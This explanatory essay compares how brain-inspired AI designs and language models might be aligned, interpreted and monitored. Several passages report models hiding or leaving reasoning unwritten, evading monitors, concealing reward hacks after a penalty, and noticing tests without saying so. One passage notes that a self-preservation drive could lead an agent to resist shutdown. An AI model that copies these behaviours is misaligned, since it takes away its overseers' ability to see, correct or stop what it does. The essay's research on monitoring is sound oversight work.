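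If a machine lacked human instincts, a loving upbringing would not replace them. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees at home from birth, and some later maimed someone. A child responds to kindness because its brain evolved to, and engineers would have to build that response into a machine.

Even if an AI had the right instincts, raising it would be slow. Byrnes thinks a simulated brain might run 1,000 times faster than a real one and get 20 years of experience in a week. But if its training included 5,000 hours of conversation with people, the conversations would take about 30 weeks, even with someone talking to it day and night. A rival company could skip the conversations. He suggests showing the system videos instead, which developers can speed up and label to show whom it should admire. But the system would keep learning after its release, and later experience might undo what it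 learned in childhood.

The second route starts from a goal such as "design a better solar cell without causing catastrophic side-effects", but nobody knows how to write a reward function that would reliably give a brain-like AI this goal. There is no example in nature to copy. Reinforcement learning researchers have spent far more effort on how to maximise rewards than on which rewards to choose, so Byrnes calls for a new field of reward function design.

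Competition threatens both approaches. Human supervision and caution slow a system down, so companies would be tempted to remove them gradually. Companies would have a similar reason to replace generous AIs with selfish, competitive ones.

### What human misconduct can show

The author who withdrew the 2017 argument thinks psychopathy alone cannot explain genocide and slavery. Psychopaths start some atrocities, but many ordinary people persuade themselves that the victims deserve it or aren't fully human, which lets them keep thinking well of themselves and avoid conflict with their peers. Others know it is wrong but go along because they fear for their families. Most of these people presumably have normal social instincts.

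An AI would face different pressures than a person does. One reply to the comment points out that a language model has no peer group to push it into cruelty. It also has no friends to lose by behaving badly. People restrain one another partly because they have roughly equal power, and an AI far more powerful than anyone around it would have little to fear from their disapproval.

Byrnes has argued both sides of this question. He thinks human decency depends largely on two innate rewards, one for other people's happiness and one for their approval. A powerful AI with only the happiness reward might drug everyone into bliss, like the robot he imagines in his criticism of LeCun. The approval reward leads people to follow social norms and take pride in being honest.

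Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they are set up in the right way. One objection is that people may be honest only because they might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out, and a sufficiently capable AI could be sure that nobody would. But people also try to live up to judges who can't catch them, such as a cartoon character they admire. Byrnes also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in his view stayed sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore.

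Infant care is a better example, because a mother has almost complete power over her baby and usually uses it for the baby's good. Asterisk reports that Geoffrey Hinton has become more optimistic about alignment for this reason. But maternal instinct mostly applies to a mother's own children, and engineers would have to make an AI feel something similar towards everyone.

A single intelligent sociopath refutes the claim that intelligence requires kindness. Tyrants are weaker evidence that power corrupts, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek power. However many people stay kind, that doesn't show that an incomplete copy of a human brain with a very different childhood would too. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people, and even if he saw one, he would hesitate to assume it holds for much larger minds.

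### Norms learned from text

A language model may not need human instincts, because it learns to write what people write. Its training text includes apologies, promises, complaints about liars and arguments about fairness. Post-training then favours the continuations that a helpful and honest person would write. Deleting all of a program's code would remove its memory leaks, but a model asked to remove the leaks will usually fix them instead, and its developers did not have to write a separate rule against deleting everything.

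Byrnes accepts that language models more or less follow instructions in a common-sense way. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that they do so because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation, and that a brain-like AI would not learn that way. A language model that predicts a person would apologise produces the apology, whereas a brain that predicts the same thing only expects to hear one. People do imitate others, but mainly those they admire, and Byrnes attributes much of this to an innate drive to be liked and admired. A brain-like AI could therefore learn exactly what people approve of from books on ethics, but its reward function would still determine whether it cared.

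Current language models fall between these two cases, because developers train them by both imitation and reward. Byrnes also argues that imitation prevents these models from working things out beyond what people already know. That claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's success at finding causes in systems that researchers had just invented. If such abilities come from reinforcement learning, his warning about reward applies to language models too.

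Language models learn human norms from text, but there is some evidence that later training can weaken the influence of those norms. OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on, and Anthropic's model behaved worse after training on tasks where it could cheat. Even so, the norms probably give a language model a better start than a brain-like AI with a badly chosen reward would have.

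Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also thinks a pretrained model is a bad starting point. He compares post-training to civilising an adult raised by wolves, except that this adult already has vast knowledge. He expects the civilised behaviour to be a thin layer over harmful tendencies, which jailbreaks can expose. The comparison is a little unfair, because a base model, unlike someone raised by wolves, was trained on a great deal of text about honesty. But it was also trained on a great deal of cruelty and fraud, and the success of jailbreaks suggests that post-training does not remove what it learned from them.

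### Expecting no more than we expect of people

Minai argues that nobody can build a generally intelligent agent that is completely aligned. He proposes a lower standard, bounded alignment, which an agent meets if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible. He thinks we should expect no more of such an agent than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

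Minai argues that a useful agent has to handle situations that nobody described to it. A robot attendant in a nursing home, for example, needs to set its own subgoals, imagine what might happen and change its plans. These abilities also make it possible for the robot to deceive and disobey. He thinks designers can't have all the usefulness and all the safety they want, though they can trade some of one for the other.

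Minai would make AI more like an animal in its architecture and drives, so that people and machines could understand each other's motives. We can guess why a bee stings when we swat at it, because we also fight back when attacked. He would also teach values from the beginning and in stages, as people house-train a puppy before its behaviour gets more complex. Byrnes's point about wolves and chimpanzees applies to this plan, though Minai agrees that the agent needs innate characteristics that make it teachable. Minai also counts self-preservation among the basic drives of any generally intelligent agent, which would give it a reason to resist being switched off. His article is a position paper and doesn't test these proposals.

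The standard is reasonable for people and dogs but harder to apply to software that a company can copy. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable. It will make an unacceptable decision about once every ten days, and a million copies will make about 100,000 a day. If the copies share a flaw, many may fail at once.

The definition is also based on how often an agent misbehaves, not on how much harm it does. An agent that ran a power grid perfectly for ten years and then shut it down in midwinter would have behaved acceptably almost all the time. We can tolerate occasional bad behaviour from a dog because a dog can do only limited damage. A usable standard for AI would have to limit the damage from a single failure, which depends on both the system's values and what people allow it to control.

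## Would human-like systems be easier to interpret than language models?

Before letting an AI run a power grid, engineers would want to examine its internal states to find out what it will do and why. Nobody can fully do this with a language model, whose knowledge, plans and habits share the same billions of weights. Some researchers expect a system organised like a human mind to be easier to examine because it would have identifiable parts. But neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century and still can't tell from its activity what someone plans to do next week.

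### Checking one part at a time

Mineault and colleagues list better cognitive architectures among the proposals that could help with assurance, or verifying that an AI system works as intended. The proposal is to scale up Bayesian models of cognition, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on new evidence. Tenenbaum's probabilistic programs are models of this kind, and people can read their assumptions in the code.

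Systems made of separate networks could also be easier to check. Suppose a household robot knocks over a vase. If perception, prediction and action are separate modules, an engineer can look at what each one passed to the next. If the perception module's output showed an empty table, the engineer can start with that module. If the output showed the vase correctly but the prediction module predicted that the arm would miss it, the fault is probably in the prediction module.

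Separate parts could also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If each of three modules can respond in 100 importantly different ways, testing them one at a time takes 300 tests, while testing every combination takes a million. But the 300 tests are enough only if the modules affect one another solely through the data they exchange and the tests cover everything one module might send another.

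A system that plans before it acts, like LeCun's, also lets people check the plan before anything moves.

### Agents that plan in plain text

The easiest way to get readable modules is to build them around a language model. Seth Herd, a co-author of the 2017 paper on neuromorphic AI, argued for this in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* in 2023, soon after the release of AutoGPT, an early agent program. In AutoGPT, a user types a goal and a script prompts the language model to divide it into subgoals. The script then prompts the model to choose an action and, afterwards, to judge whether it has achieved the subgoal. The program also stores its memories as text.

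Herd compares this arrangement to ACT-R, with a language model in place of the component that selects the next step. Because the parts communicate in English, a supervisor can read and edit the goal, the plan and the memories. Herd calls this "an enormous benefit" but does not think it solves alignment.

Other designers of what they call safety-first cognitive architectures want a stricter separation. In Eric Drexler's open agency model, different AI systems or people can set the goals, draft plans, choose between them, carry them out and check the results. One system could then draft a plan to cut the power grid's costs, and a different system or a person would approve it. Supervisors could also pause the system, edit the text and resume, or give some parts no lasting memory.

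In 2023, Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed Cognitive Emulation, which would limit an AI system to reasoning in steps like those a person would take, so that a person could follow them. No component would be far more capable than a human, and the system would get powerful results by combining many such steps. To schedule repairs to the grid, for example, it would list the constraints and rule out dates one by one instead of producing a finished schedule from one large network. Conjecture published few details at the time. This limit on reasoning is hard to enforce because a language model can write out human-like steps and still reach its answer in another way.

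A plan in AutoGPT is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the program feeds the plan into the next prompt, where it influences what happens. But the text doesn't show what goes on inside the model during each call, such as why it chose particular subgoals. Herd assumed that a language model alone could not stop to predict outcomes before deciding. A supervisor learns less from the text between calls if the model can work out more within a single call. Herd also warned that the cost of calling large models might lead developers to build systems that do their main processing in something other than natural language.

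### What the diagram of modules leaves out

A component labelled "world model" is usually a neural network, so an engineer who inspects it will find weights. In the design by Rao and colleagues, the action "drive to the store" would be a list of numbers that determines a much longer list, the weights of a lower network. LeCun's planner predicts vectors that training selects because they are predictable, so people may not have words for what they represent. For example, one number might combine the position of a cup with the glare on the table.

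The labels can also be wrong, because a designer who names a module is guessing what it will do after training. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had a slow module that was supposed to do abstract planning, but the model did almost as well when an ordinary transformer replaced both of its modules.

Modules that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Suppose a robot's perception module estimates the distance to a toddler and reports how uncertain the estimate is. If the robot's planner was trained in a bright laboratory, where the uncertainty was always low, it may have learned to ignore the uncertainty. In a dim corridor, the perception module correctly reports high uncertainty, but the planner still drives the robot forward.

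Training the modules together might fix this but could make the signals between them harder to interpret. If the perception module learns to send whatever helps the planner, the number labelled "distance" might become smaller for fragile objects, because a smaller number makes the planner keep away from them. Engineers could prevent this by training the perception module separately to output true distances, though the system might then perform worse.

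### Neuroscience on a microchip

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines, while it ran three video games. They knew every connection and could record the state of every transistor, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

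One standard method is to damage part of a brain and see which behaviour disappears. Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. A little under half made no difference when disabled, and about as many stopped all three games. Some stopped only one game, because they carry out basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed and another did not. A careless researcher might conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. Using other methods, Jonas and Kording found that the activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the screen, but this explained little about how the chip worked.

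This is a problem for the modularity argument, because the 6502 is modular. Its designers gave it separate parts for arithmetic, storage and decoding instructions, yet the standard methods did not produce a good account of those parts, even with complete recordings. An engineer can understand the chip with the designers' documents. No such documents exist for a network that has learned its own way of working, whether or not its layout resembles a brain.

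Mineault and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. Jonas and Kording had complete data on the physical parts but could not work out the algorithm from it. The developers of a brain-inspired network would likewise know its parts and its intended task, but would still have to discover the algorithm it had learned.

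Neuroscientists can use electrodes in the brain to decode a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text. But they first train the decoder on many examples in which they know what the person was trying to say, and no similar collection exists for hidden plans.

A brain-inspired program would be easier to study than a brain, because engineers could record every unit and rerun the same moment with one unit changed. They can do the same with a language model. Mineault and colleagues propose studying digital twins of sensory systems with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside artificial networks. A brain-like network would therefore have no obvious initial advantage over a language model, since researchers would use many of the same tools on both.

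### Reasoning that no longer reaches the page

Language models often write out their reasoning in words, an advantage that most brain-inspired designs lack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. The signs were fairly good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there.

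By December, many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected, according to its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One of these properties is models' need to write down their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

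Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that recent models have become better at evading monitors in tests.

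OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes. Models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-J(\theta)/T}$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the total that pre-training is designed to maximize and $T$ is the number of tokens, so pre-training lowers perplexity directly. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. One plausible explanation is that when a text omits the middle steps of a calculation, the model has to do them internally to predict the last line.

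Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

Some architectural changes also lead models to do more reasoning without writing it down. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Brains also send signals in loops. The resemblance is loose, but the model may have become harder to interpret by becoming slightly more like a brain. LeCun's planner would leave even more of its reasoning unwritten, since it would compare possible futures without putting any of them into words.

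### A penalty that removed the words

Training can also make written reasoning misleading. Google found that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

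If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A supervisor who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was going away. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

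This mechanism isn't specific to language models. If a brain-inspired robot displayed its plans on a screen and its developers penalised every plan that looked dangerous, training could change the displayed plans without changing the robot's actions.

The loss may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They use mutual information, which one can write for this purpose as

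$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x, z)}{P(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the request, $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the output. If the reasoning raises the probability of the output from 0.25 to 0.75, it contributes $\log 3$, or about 1.1. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, for example by compressing it, and monitoring improved in every case. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. However, reasoning can predict an output well without revealing the motive for it. "I will recommend the second supplier" is very informative about the answer and says nothing about why.

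### Reading the activity itself

If a model doesn't write its reasoning down, researchers have to look for it in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate these numbers into sentences. One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. In simplified form, training minimises

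$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. A vague description makes the second network's job harder, so training favours detail. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators using these translations were better than those without them at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

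Training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the two networks could in principle develop a code in which "the user is a nurse" stands for something unrelated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. It does this by estimating how small changes in the model's internal state affect its later output. When a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a good lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers. The original lens averaged its estimates over many positions in the text, including very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, which makes it more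 reliable at finding intermediate results like "Texas".

These tools still fall well short of explaining a whole model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translation into text has worked well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it in production. Lindsey does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

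The translation method also depends on the model's ability to produce English, which a brain-inspired system might not have. The verbaliser and reconstructor both start as copies of the model they explain, which can already turn its internal states into English. A planner trained on video has no English to start from, so researchers would probably have to train a translator on examples that people had labelled, which would require knowing what the planner's vectors meant in the first place. In this respect, a language model may be easier to interpret than a system whose thought comes before language.

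### Which comparison the evidence allows

Nobody has measured whether people can explain the failures of a brain-inspired system better than those of a language model of similar ability. Rao's small navigation agent is easier to follow than GPT-6 Astra, but so is almost any system that small. It is also unfair to compare the diagram of a future architecture with the weights of a finished model.

Researchers can compare how systems store their plans and assumptions. People can read a text file or a short program without special tools, but they need imperfect translators to read activations. Both human-like systems and language models can use either kind of storage. People can read Tenenbaum's programs and AutoGPT's plans directly, but not LeCun's predicted states or Astra's unwritten mathematics. Copying the brain's division of labour doesn't by itself make a system readable. Designers who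 want a readable system have to require that its parts communicate in a form people understand, then check that the important reasoning actually passes through those messages.

Researchers could adapt the benchmark with the misaligned model to test a modular design. They could train the same hidden fault into a modular agent and a single-network agent that perform the same tasks equally well, then compare how often investigators find it in each. They would need to let the fault arise through training, because a fault placed in one module by hand would be unrealistically easy to find.

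### Reading a plan and stopping it

Even a perfectly readable system can be hard to control. If an agent's plan shows that it will shut down a substation in ten seconds, its operators may have no time to intervene. Dividing a system into modules can make it easier to control, even when the modules are opaque. For example, an operator can disconnect a robot's policy network from its motors and leave its cameras and world model running.

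Google's accident shows that developers must also be careful about how they use what they read in a model's reasoning. They can use a suspicious line to block an action or to find and close a loophole in a task. But if they train the model not to write such lines, the behaviour may continue without the warning.

Editing a plan is also less effective than changing a goal. If an operator deletes "switch off the alarm" from an agent's text file, the next prompt changes, but the model may write the same line again if its goal is easier to reach with the alarm off.
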